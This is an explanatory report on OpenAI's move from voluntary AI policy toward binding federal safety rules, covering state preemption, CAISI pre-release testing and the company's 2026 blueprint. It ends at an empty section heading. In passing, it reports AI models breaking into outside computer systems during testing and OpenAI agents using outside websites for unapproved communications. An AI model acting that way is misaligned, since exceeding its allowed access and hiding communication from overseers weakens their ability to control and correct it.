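# OpenAI's Shift from Light-Touch AI Policy to Binding Federal Safety Rules

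## What did OpenAI do in September 2026, and why was it news?

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked the US Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules for the most capable AI systems before it adjourned in December. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), a post on the company's website. He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He also endorsed four California bills, two of which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that week.

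OpenAI's call for binding rules was news partly because, in March 2025, the company had asked the White House for a voluntary arrangement and for relief from state AI laws. Euronews called the change a "U-turn" in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026), published two days after Lehane's post. The timing also mattered. In *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report, Shah (2026) described the request alongside a run of incidents in which AI models from several developers, including OpenAI, had got into outside computer systems during testing. Shah also noted that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

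OpenAI's request for a law put it at odds with President Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Within a week, Trump had called the alarm about AI a "hoax", and Johnson had said of the AI companies that "they can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Lehane referred readers to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published in June that already called for compulsory government testing of the most capable models. In September, OpenAI added a deadline and supported some state bills it had not endorsed before.

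### Who makes AI law in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), found that federal policy statements had not led to significant federal legislation and that the states had taken the lead. In 2025 all 50 states introduced AI bills, and 38 adopted or enacted AI laws. Most of these measures have little to do with the most powerful models. The most relevant exceptions are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which set safety requirements for the companies that build those models. Technology companies call the mix of state laws a "patchwork" and object to it mainly because one product may have to satisfy many different rules.

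A president cannot override the patchwork of state AI laws alone, because an executive order directs federal agencies and does not repeal state statutes. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) describes how Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and on 11 December signed Executive Order 14365, which targeted state AI rules and used federal funding to pressure states. The White House followed with a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) that the framework urged Congress to change the law but did not change it either.

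Congress has the power of preemption, which the president lacks. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can go further by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject at all. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption in the AI debate as the idea that Congress should override state laws with national standards. An attempt to restrict state AI laws failed in the Senate in July 2025.

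Whether preemption makes the rules stricter or looser depends on the federal law that replaces the state laws. A weak federal law leaves companies with fewer duties than before, while a demanding one can give them more, though the duties would be the same nationwide. This is why Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption where the federal standard is too weak. It is also why we can't learn much from a politician's or a company's support for "a national standard" until that standard is written.

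The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state rules aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but only for three years. It would not affect general laws or laws on how people use AI products, according to WLF (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group. Under that wording, a state probably could no longer tell a developer how to test a model in training, but could still tell a hospital how it may use the finished product.

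OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for a process in which states first pass similar laws and Congress then adopts their common content for the whole country. In its June blueprint, the company wanted the federal law to preempt state laws on the same safety risks.

Passing such a bill is slow. Both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, which in practice requires votes from both parties, and WLF judged that preemption would require bipartisan compromise. Bills that haven't passed by the end of a two-year Congress expire. The Congress that Lehane addressed would end in early January 2027, after elections in November 2026. One week after the request, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action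 before those elections was essentially gone. That left the lame-duck session, the weeks after the elections when the old Congress still sits.

### Promises and duties

A voluntary commitment is a company's promise about its own conduct. If the company breaks it, critics can complain and customers can leave, but no authority can fine the company merely for breaking the promise. A binding duty comes from a law, which also makes someone responsible for enforcing it and sets a penalty for breaking it.

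On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough, OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of its systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies agreed to keep robust internal controls and bring in external auditors. Trump called the deal "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of any consequence for a company that breaks it, and noted that the signatories can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

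OpenAI's June blueprint also covers outside audits, but it proposes making them a legal requirement. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year and would face "enforceable consequences" if they failed to meet their safety obligations. A developer that skipped its audit would risk a penalty under such a law, whereas under the accord it would risk embarrassment. Penalties could vary in severity. At the severe end, Florida's attorney general proposed criminal sanctions in September 2026, including a power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

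### Models, tests and the power to stop a release

The rules in dispute concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can build. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about a week before its request to Congress. Lehane wanted the rules to be "capability-based", meaning they would apply to a model because of what it can do. They would cover a model able to give serious help with a biological weapon, but not a small company's customer-service chatbot.

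The federal office that examines these models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025, according to NIST. It works with developers through voluntary agreements, such as the testing agreements it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It has since been renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to the title of its official NIST page. Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in an executive order he signed on the day of the accord, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Most documents in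 the debate over OpenAI's request use the older name, CAISI.

CAISI's best-known task is pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Developers frequently give the office a version with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. By May 2026, the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

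Private bodies can also do the checking, through independent assessments or compliance audits. An independent assessment is a technical examination of a model or its safeguards by an outside body. For example, a specialist laboratory might measure every few months how much of a developer's research its own AI systems carry out. A compliance audit is an outside check that the developer follows the law and its own published safety framework. If a company has promised to test whether every new model could help with biological weapons, the auditor finds out whether it ran the tests and acted on the results. An assessor needs access to the model, whereas an auditor can do much of the work from records and interviews. A company with a dangerous model could pass its audit if it had faithfully followed a weak framework.

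These checks can stop a release only if somebody has blocking power, the legal authority to halt or reverse it. A Senate draft from September 2026 would have given the federal government that power over unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's June blueprint would not have. It proposed that CAISI evaluate models and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release a model and could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, observed in its commentary on the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. "Mandatory" can therefore mean that a developer must submit a model for testing or that it must wait for permission to release it.

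Much of the urgency comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of successively more capable AI systems. In the full version, a model would design and train a better successor, which would do the same in turn, without researchers directing the work. Lehane wrote in September that this was not happening, although AI agents could already perform some research tasks that take skilled people several days. He called that "evidence of the direction of travel" but not yet recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had used the term more loosely in June, when it described AI that accelerates AI development as an early sign of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. The difference matters because a legal duty to report progress toward recursive self-improvement would mean little without an agreed way to measure it.

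Lehane's other worry was misalignment, which is when a model pursues an objective in ways its developers or users did not intend or allow. A model can be misaligned without malice or consciousness. For example, Shah reported that OpenAI agents used more than ten outside websites for communications nobody had approved.

### The people and the main dates

Three OpenAI executives appear repeatedly in this history. Sam Altman, the chief executive, met congressional leaders in the week the company published its blueprint, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Greg Brockman, the president, attended the White House meeting on 29 September. He also personally funds a super PAC, a political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate that spending with candidates. Lehane, the head of global affairs, leads the company's dealings with governments.

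The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so OpenAI's request will now go to a Democratic Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

- **16 May 2023:** Altman tells a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models.
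- **March 2025:** OpenAI asks the White House for a voluntary federal arrangement and relief from state AI laws.
- **July 2025:** The Senate defeats an attempt to restrict state AI laws.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI rules.
- **2 June 2026:** OpenAI publishes its blueprint for a federal framework.
- **9 September 2026:** Lehane asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules before it adjourns.
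- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI and five other companies sign the voluntary White House accord.
- **December 2026:** The outgoing Congress nears adjournment, a month after Democrats won both chambers of the next one.

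## What did OpenAI ask governments for before 2026?

OpenAI had asked Congress for binding rules once before 2026. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT launched, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable AI models. In March 2025, the company instead requested a voluntary arrangement, which was much less strict and which it gave up in 2026.

### The licensing proposal of May 2023

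Altman gave the fullest version of the plan when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Safety standards would include tests that a model must pass before release, for example to check whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He also wanted independent audits by experts outside both the company and the agency, who would judge whether a model met the thresholds.

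A licensing agency could stop a release by refusing a license. Senator Lindsey Graham, who compared AI developers to the operators of nuclear power plants, asked whether the threat of losing a license and going out of business would be a good incentive. Altman replied that an agency should "clearly" have that power. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint includes no comparable power and leaves the developer to decide whether to release a model.

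Altman wanted to limit the scheme to a few companies. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used to train a model, but that he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Small companies, academic researchers and open-source developers would be exempt from licensing. Altman had thus suggested in 2023 the kind of "capability-based" rules that Lehane called for in September 2026.

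The scheme would also not have applied to OpenAI's existing products. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that today's models did not need a licensing agency. He said the need would arise on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which "may take a long time". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other companies did not make the same offer, though a skeptic could say it committed OpenAI to little. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, told Graham that the country did not need a new agency and argued instead for rules on particular uses of AI.

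Altman's written testimony was more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. Registration is much weaker than licensing because, on its own, it gives the government no say over a release. Altman also called for internal and external testing before release, publication of the results, and standards that experts could update as the technology changed. The written testimony did not ask Congress to override state laws.

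### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Five weeks after the hearing, Perrigo (2023) reported in the TIME investigation *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had been working to weaken the most comprehensive AI law then in preparation. Perrigo obtained European Commission records through freedom of information requests. The main document was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT.

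The draft AI Act sorted AI systems mostly by how people use them. "High-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because the same model can screen applicants or write a limerick. In the white paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company then proposed specific amendments:

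- The draft exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, but withdrew the exemption if they had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI wanted providers to keep it if they regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.
- An amendment in the European Parliament would have made a system high-risk if it produced text that falsely appeared to be human-written. OpenAI wanted to drop this and rely on the Act's separate rules on disclosing AI-generated content.
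- A "substantial modification" of a system required a new conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety, unless they turned out to cause harm.
- In education and employment, OpenAI wanted the high-risk label to cover decisions about people, and not help with writing a job description or drafting exam questions.

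Some of this was sound. Under the draft's wording on misuse, a company that investigated how people might abuse its model could lose an exemption that a competitor that investigated less would keep. However, OpenAI's replacement would have relied heavily on the provider's own assessments and safeguards. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI was basically saying "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI did not argue against having a law, though. In the white paper, it praised the EU for attempting one, expected it to be a "key mechanism" for public trust, and asked for a quick way to add new high-risk uses to the list.

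Parliament's version of June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. It dropped the amendment on human-seeming text and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Leufer said a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Parliament still had to negotiate with the EU's member governments, although Perrigo called this the final text. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is dated 13 June 2024.

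That law puts duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. The European Union's *Article 55* (2024) also requires them to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. The threshold for this category is 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, which the Commission equates with a training cost of tens of millions of euros. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. OpenAI's customer guide, *EU AI Act*, says the company publishes training summaries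 to comply with them.

OpenAI kept its models from being classed as high-risk by default, but the models themselves still became subject to binding rules, which the white paper had not proposed. By June 2023, a spokesperson had told Perrigo that OpenAI supported a separate category for "foundation models", Parliament's term for powerful models trained on large amounts of data.

It is hard to tell how much of the outcome OpenAI caused. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments. In October 2022 the US government also warned that imposing risk-management duties on all providers of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome", according to *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (Open Future, 2022). ChatGPT's popularity, which came after the white paper, then took EU legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European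 Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

Perrigo contrasted the lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation, which is fair up to a point. OpenAI resisted strict duties in Brussels on products it was already selling, while Altman proposed strict duties in Washington on models that nobody had built yet. These positions do not contradict each other, but together they would reserve the heaviest rules for future models. In May 2023, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he later withdrew the warning. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the white paper at policymakers' request, and that both the Act and the company's public statements had since evolved.

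### The submission of March 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI sent its proposals to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 13 March. The 15-page submission, Lehane (2025), has five parts, and the first is headed "Preemption".

In that part, Lehane proposed a partnership between AI companies and the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI three months later. Companies would have a single "front door" to the federal government, so a developer with a question about, say, biological weapons would not have to approach several security agencies. Officials would learn about new abilities and risks, compare American models with foreign ones, check foreign models for back doors,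 and coordinate technical standards for testing and safeguarding frontier models.

In return, Lehane wanted the government to share classified intelligence on threats with participating companies, protect any information they handed over, and make it easier for them to get government contracts. They would also receive "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. As an example of such a rule, Lehane cited SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

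The proposal resembles a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, but Lehane stated hardly any conditions. Companies did not have to pass a test, publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. A company could apparently get relief from state safety law by taking part in a program whose demands it could decline. Lehane told Axios in the same month that a voluntary body could test models and that the companies would in return gain protection from dozens of state AI laws.

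To show the need for relief, Lehane cited "781 and counting" AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. That number is a poor measure of the burden because it counts proposals, most of which never become law, and includes AI bills of every kind, while the preemption Lehane spelled out concerned only frontier model security. In March 2025 no state had yet enacted a safety law aimed at frontier developers. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane made a broader request that Washington "guarantee" that state legislation would not undermine America's lead. A reader could take the submission as a narrow request about a few safety bills or as a first step toward much broader preemption.

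OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption of state laws "will require an act of Congress". The White House could reorganize the AI Safety Institute and share intelligence, but it could not provide preemption, the part of the bargain that companies would value most. So even in its light-touch period, OpenAI was asking for a federal statute, which would have limited what states could require of developers without replacing those requirements with federal ones.

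In the other four parts, Lehane asked for looser export controls for friendly countries and continued limits on China, a legal right to train models on copyrighted material, faster construction of power lines and data centers, and quicker approval of AI tools for federal agencies. In a summary published the same day (OpenAI, 2025), the company described the regulatory part as a "voluntary partnership" and complained of "overly burdensome state laws". It did not mention preemption or liability protection by name.

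### Does competition with China rule out binding rules?

Lehane's case for this arrangement rested on competition with China. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. The country that leads in AI will shape how the rest of the world uses it, and America's lead is narrow and shrinking. Lehane's evidence was R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
2. States can enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
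3. State laws therefore burden American developers with costs that their Chinese competitors avoid, and may also leave them with worse training data.
4. The federal government should shield American developers from these laws and work with them voluntarily.

The point about enforcement is plausible. California can sue a company in San Francisco and collect a fine, but it would struggle to collect one from a company in Hangzhou with no American assets, and it cannot recall a model that anybody can download. Lehane didn't show how much this matters. He wrote only that state laws "could" impose burdensome requirements and "may" hinder competitiveness, and he gave no estimate of the cost and no example of a model that a state law had delayed.

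If a patchwork of state laws slows American companies down, that is a reason to have one set of federal rules, but those rules could be either mandatory or voluntary. To conclude that they should be voluntary, Lehane also needed to argue that binding rules would do more harm than good.

Lehane could have defended that claim by extending the point about enforcement, since federal law is also easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. But the federal government has more power over foreign suppliers than California does, because it controls imports and exports and can ban a product nationwide. Lehane relied on those powers elsewhere in the submission when he asked for coordinated global bans on Huawei chips and other Chinese AI infrastructure.

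The argument from China has real force against a slow federal approval process, but very little against audits, reporting or security standards. If America's lead is a matter of months, a year-long licensing process could lose it. A duty to report serious incidents would hardly affect it. Requiring developers to secure their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, might even protect the lead, because it would make models harder for a foreign government to steal, and Lehane listed Chinese economic espionage among the risks.

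If accepted in full, the argument would also count against almost any domestic rule that Chinese companies can ignore. Lehane applied it to copyright, warning that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not. Yet the submission's principles for democratic AI also said that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't". It is hard to see who would hold them accountable in a voluntary partnership that shielded them from state law.

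OpenAI treated competition with China as a reason not to have rules at home in 2025, but two years earlier it had treated it as a reason to extend rules to other countries. When Graham told Altman in 2023 that regulation would never quite work without doing something about China, Altman answered that there had to be standards or controls with global effect.

### Altman's return to the Senate in May 2025

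On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by attacking European regulation. In his prepared statement, published in the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), Altman argued for chips, energy and data centers. The statement mentioned "common-sense restrictions to prevent harm" but did not propose an agency, a license or any other safety law.

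Cruz asked Altman a leading question about how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman's reply made headlines: "I think that would be disastrous", according to a machine transcript of the hearing hosted by Coconote. He then said that AI companies need computing power, algorithms and data, and cannot make the best models if any of these is missing. That may explain why rules on data or infrastructure would hurt, but not what is wrong with testing a finished model.

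Accounts of this exchange differ. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) accurately reported that Altman rejected prior approval by the government. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarized him as rejecting proposals that developers vet their own systems before release, a much weaker requirement that Cruz had not asked about. Cruz's description of Europe was also misleading as applied to companies like OpenAI. The EU's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models require evaluation, risk reduction, notification and reporting, but not a permit.

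Altman's other answers were milder. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether a risk-based approach was the best way to set guardrails without stifling innovation, and Altman agreed. He promised to work with Senator Bernie Moreno on protecting children. When asked what would keep America ahead of China, he listed "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" among other things. He supported some regulation but was less enthusiastic about it than the executives beside him. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set AI standards, Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful," while the heads of AMD and CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft all said yes.

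Altman did reverse his position on licensing, even allowing for Cruz's wording. In 2023 he had proposed an agency that would decide whether a model had passed its tests before release, which is a prior approval process. Fortune (2025) called his new testimony "worlds away" from the old. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

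Altman's forecasts make the change harder to explain on safety grounds. In 2023 he told Hirono that licensing would be necessary as AI approached AGI, which was perhaps a long time off. In his prepared statement of May 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was now "confident" of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He had stopped asking for a license even though, by his own account, the situation that called for one was much closer. Lehane had offered a reason in March, when he told Axios that companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with releasing their technology responsibly and that the biggest risk might be missing the opportunity. But Lehane's claim was about the models of 2025, so it does little to answer Altman's earlier worry about AGI.

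### The moratorium and the December executive order

Two weeks after the hearing, on 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years. The bill exempted laws that ease the use of AI and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. Republicans chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

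Senate Republicans made the ban a condition of federal broadband money to satisfy the chamber's rules for budget bills. Many governors and state attorneys general of both parties objected. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety, but Blackburn withdrew and moved to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July.

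The House moratorium differed from OpenAI's March proposal in scope, conditions, and duration. Lehane had proposed preempting state rules on frontier model security, and only for companies that joined the federal partnership. The moratorium would also have suspended state laws on matters such as automated hiring decisions, and it would have covered every company without requiring anything in return. It would have lasted ten years, whereas Lehane had not specified a duration.

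Altman came closest to a position on the idea at the May hearing, when Cruz asked whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws, or some other form of preemption. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant, but he liked the thought of a single, light-touch federal approach and said he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of rules. He was supporting preemption in general, but not quite the moratorium, which would have removed state rules without creating a federal approach. He was also speaking before the House had voted, so we cannot tell from his answers whether OpenAI wanted the Senate to keep the provision or regretted its defeat.

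After Congress refused to act, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funds from the states that had them. Finally, it directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI.

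The order pursued a goal that OpenAI shared, replacing the patchwork of state laws with a national policy, but it relied on lawsuits against states and cuts to their funding, neither of which Lehane had proposed in the company's March submission. That submission and the May testimony came before the order, so they don't show whether OpenAI welcomed it. By the time of the order, the company had also begun to deal with state legislatures directly, including in a letter about California's SB 53.

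## What binding federal rules did OpenAI ask for in 2026?

OpenAI's requests to Washington became more specific and demanding during 2026. In February, Lehane called for a national standard without listing any duties. In June, the company published a list of duties for developers and a plan for mandatory government testing. In September, it added rules on misaligned models and a deadline for Congress.

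### The February call for a national standard

Lehane (2026) called for "one clear national standard for the most powerful AI systems" in *AI raises the stakes for national security*, a Fox News opinion article published on 13 February. States would continue to handle consumer protection, civil rights, and the use of AI in schools, workplaces and public services. Lehane called this division of labor "harmonization" and did not mention preemption.

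Lehane argued that the worst risks call for prevention, which takes technical expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has. In his view, states acting alone often have to settle for holding companies liable after harm occurs. California's SB 53, which he praised in the same article, is a partial exception because it makes developers disclose how they manage severe risks before anything goes wrong.

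Lehane compared AI to cars, for which the federal government sets safety standards and requires testing and seatbelts before they reach the road. He also mentioned aviation and food and drug safety, but these industries have very different rules. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can order a recall later. Lehane did not say which model he preferred. He praised CAISI's ability to test AI systems before wide release, but he did not write that developers should have to submit their systems for testing.

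### The duties in the June blueprint

OpenAI answered that question in its blueprint, which it dated 2 June and announced a day later in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). In the blueprint, the company took the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as a foundation and proposed seven duties as the minimum for a federal law:

- Developers would evaluate their models for severe risks, add safeguards and explain why they consider the remaining risk under control. The risks are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment and progress toward recursive self-improvement.
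- They would publish a safety framework, along with reports on how they evaluate risks, apply safeguards and decide whether to release a model. They could redact trade secrets and details that would compromise security.
- Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit by an independent auditor. It would also cover internal controls and governance, under common standards that work across jurisdictions.
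- Developers would report critical safety incidents involving deployed models, such as dangerous behavior by a model or unauthorized access to sensitive model weights.
- They would protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal insiders.
- Employees could report severe risks, safety failures or violations of the law to company leaders or regulators, with legal protection against retaliation.
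- Developers that failed in their duties on transparency, reporting or safety would face penalties.

Under the evaluation duty, a developer would assess its own model and safeguards. If a company found that a new model could help a chemist past a difficult step in making a nerve agent, it would have to add a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks such requests, and then explain why it considers the remaining risk manageable. OpenAI did not propose a level of risk at which the law would forbid a release. The assessment would depend on how the company deploys the model, so a version for vetted security researchers could have fewer restrictions than a public chatbot.

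The duty to report incidents covered deployed models, so developers would apparently not have had to report a model that broke into an outside computer system during testing. Several developers had such incidents in the following months, and Lehane proposed a rule to cover them in September.

On liability, OpenAI wrote that the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and "should not provide blanket safe harbors". In March 2025, Lehane had asked for liability protection for companies that joined a voluntary partnership. The 2026 wording would still allow narrower protection, such as for developers that pass their audits, though OpenAI did not propose it.

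OpenAI left Congress to decide the size of fines, the agency that would impose them, and the deadline for reporting an incident. The yearly audit would apply to "large frontier developers" and government testing to "the most capable frontier models", but OpenAI defined neither term. A company just below the frontier could not tell from the blueprint whether the law would apply to it.

### How would the government test models before release?

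OpenAI also proposed a compulsory federal evaluation, which would work as follows:

1. Congress makes CAISI a permanent office and funds it. The director reports to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official, and other agencies lend the office experts, data and classified computers.
2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, Congress requires developers to put their most capable models through an evaluation before public release.
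3. CAISI tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and then assesses the risk of the system as the public would use it.
4. CAISI recommends changes. It cannot approve or block the release.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes CAISI's findings and its own response.
6. If CAISI misses the statutory deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty.
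7. Later versions need a new evaluation only if they cross a threshold, which lets the developer make smaller updates freely.

The testing requirement has no start date. OpenAI advised Congress to give CAISI new responsibilities gradually, along with the staff and money to carry them out, but did not say who would decide when the office was ready. Gradual expansion is sensible, because mandatory tests would not protect anyone if the office could not perform them. But it also means that Congress could adopt the whole blueprint and still leave testing voluntary for years.

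Having to publish CAISI's findings would put the most pressure on a developer. If CAISI found that users could easily bypass a model's safeguards against bioweapons requests, the developer could still release the model, but it would have to disclose the finding and explain its decision. Customers and legislators would notice, and a plaintiff might later cite the finding in court. This pressure would work best on a company that cares about its reputation, and mostly after the release, when the dangerous model was already in use.

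OpenAI had a legitimate reason to want a deadline. Without one, an underfunded office could delay a release for months and in effect acquire the blocking power OpenAI did not want it to have. But the blueprint would excuse the developer whenever CAISI ran out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". The public would then bear the risk of an understaffed office. OpenAI also did not address delays that the developer causes, for instance by handing over a model late. Congress could address these by starting the review period only when CAISI has full access.

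Altman made the same distinction between testing and permission when he visited Congress in early June. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* described an implicit bargain in which the government would pay for tests to find problems but would not issue licenses.

OpenAI also asked for a rule requiring periodic independent assessments, because a test before public release would miss a model that a company uses only internally, perhaps to speed up its own research. Organizations certified by CAISI would examine powerful models in internal use, the company's security and monitoring, and its progress toward recursive self-improvement. They would report to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether further safeguards were needed.

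OpenAI acknowledged that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure that progress, so CAISI would first have to develop them. Developers would then share their own measurements, and the assessors would check them using CAISI's methods. OpenAI wanted CAISI to treat this as urgent and to give grants to new assessment organizations. It did not say how often assessments should happen, although a yearly check could easily miss a rapid change.

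The rest of the blueprint mostly concerns what the government should do. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but a system would only have to undergo the evaluation, not do well in it. OpenAI also asked for stronger export controls, more investment in biodefense and cybersecurity, and "legal certainty" for developers that share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents.

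### Which state laws would Congress override?

OpenAI wanted Congress to "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once the comprehensive federal framework was in place. States would keep their role in areas beyond frontier safety, such as youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education and literacy.

California could therefore still require parental controls on a chatbot or regulate a data center's electricity use, but it could no longer tell OpenAI how to manage the risk that a model helps somebody build a biological weapon. The federal law would largely replace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, on which it is modeled.

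OpenAI wanted the risks covered by federal law, rather than the particular duties it imposed, to determine what states could no longer regulate. If Congress passed a law on cyberattack risks that didn't require outside audits, a state probably couldn't require them for those risks either.

The timing is also unclear, because a framework could be "in place" when the president signs the law or when the new system is working. On the first reading, states would lose their safety laws while CAISI was still hiring testers. On the second, developers would have to follow both state and federal rules for a while. OpenAI (2026) repeated the condition in a policy agenda on 3 June without clarifying which it meant. In either case, the company was asking for a federal law that combined preemption with duties, unlike the failed 2025 moratorium, which contained no duties.

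The effect on ordinary lawsuits is less clear. If a frontier model contributed to a disaster, victims might sue under a state's general negligence law, which does not single out AI. OpenAI's wish to preserve liability for severe harms suggests that such suits would survive, but it did not say so in the preemption clause. Unless Congress were clearer, courts would have to decide.

### What happened between June and September?

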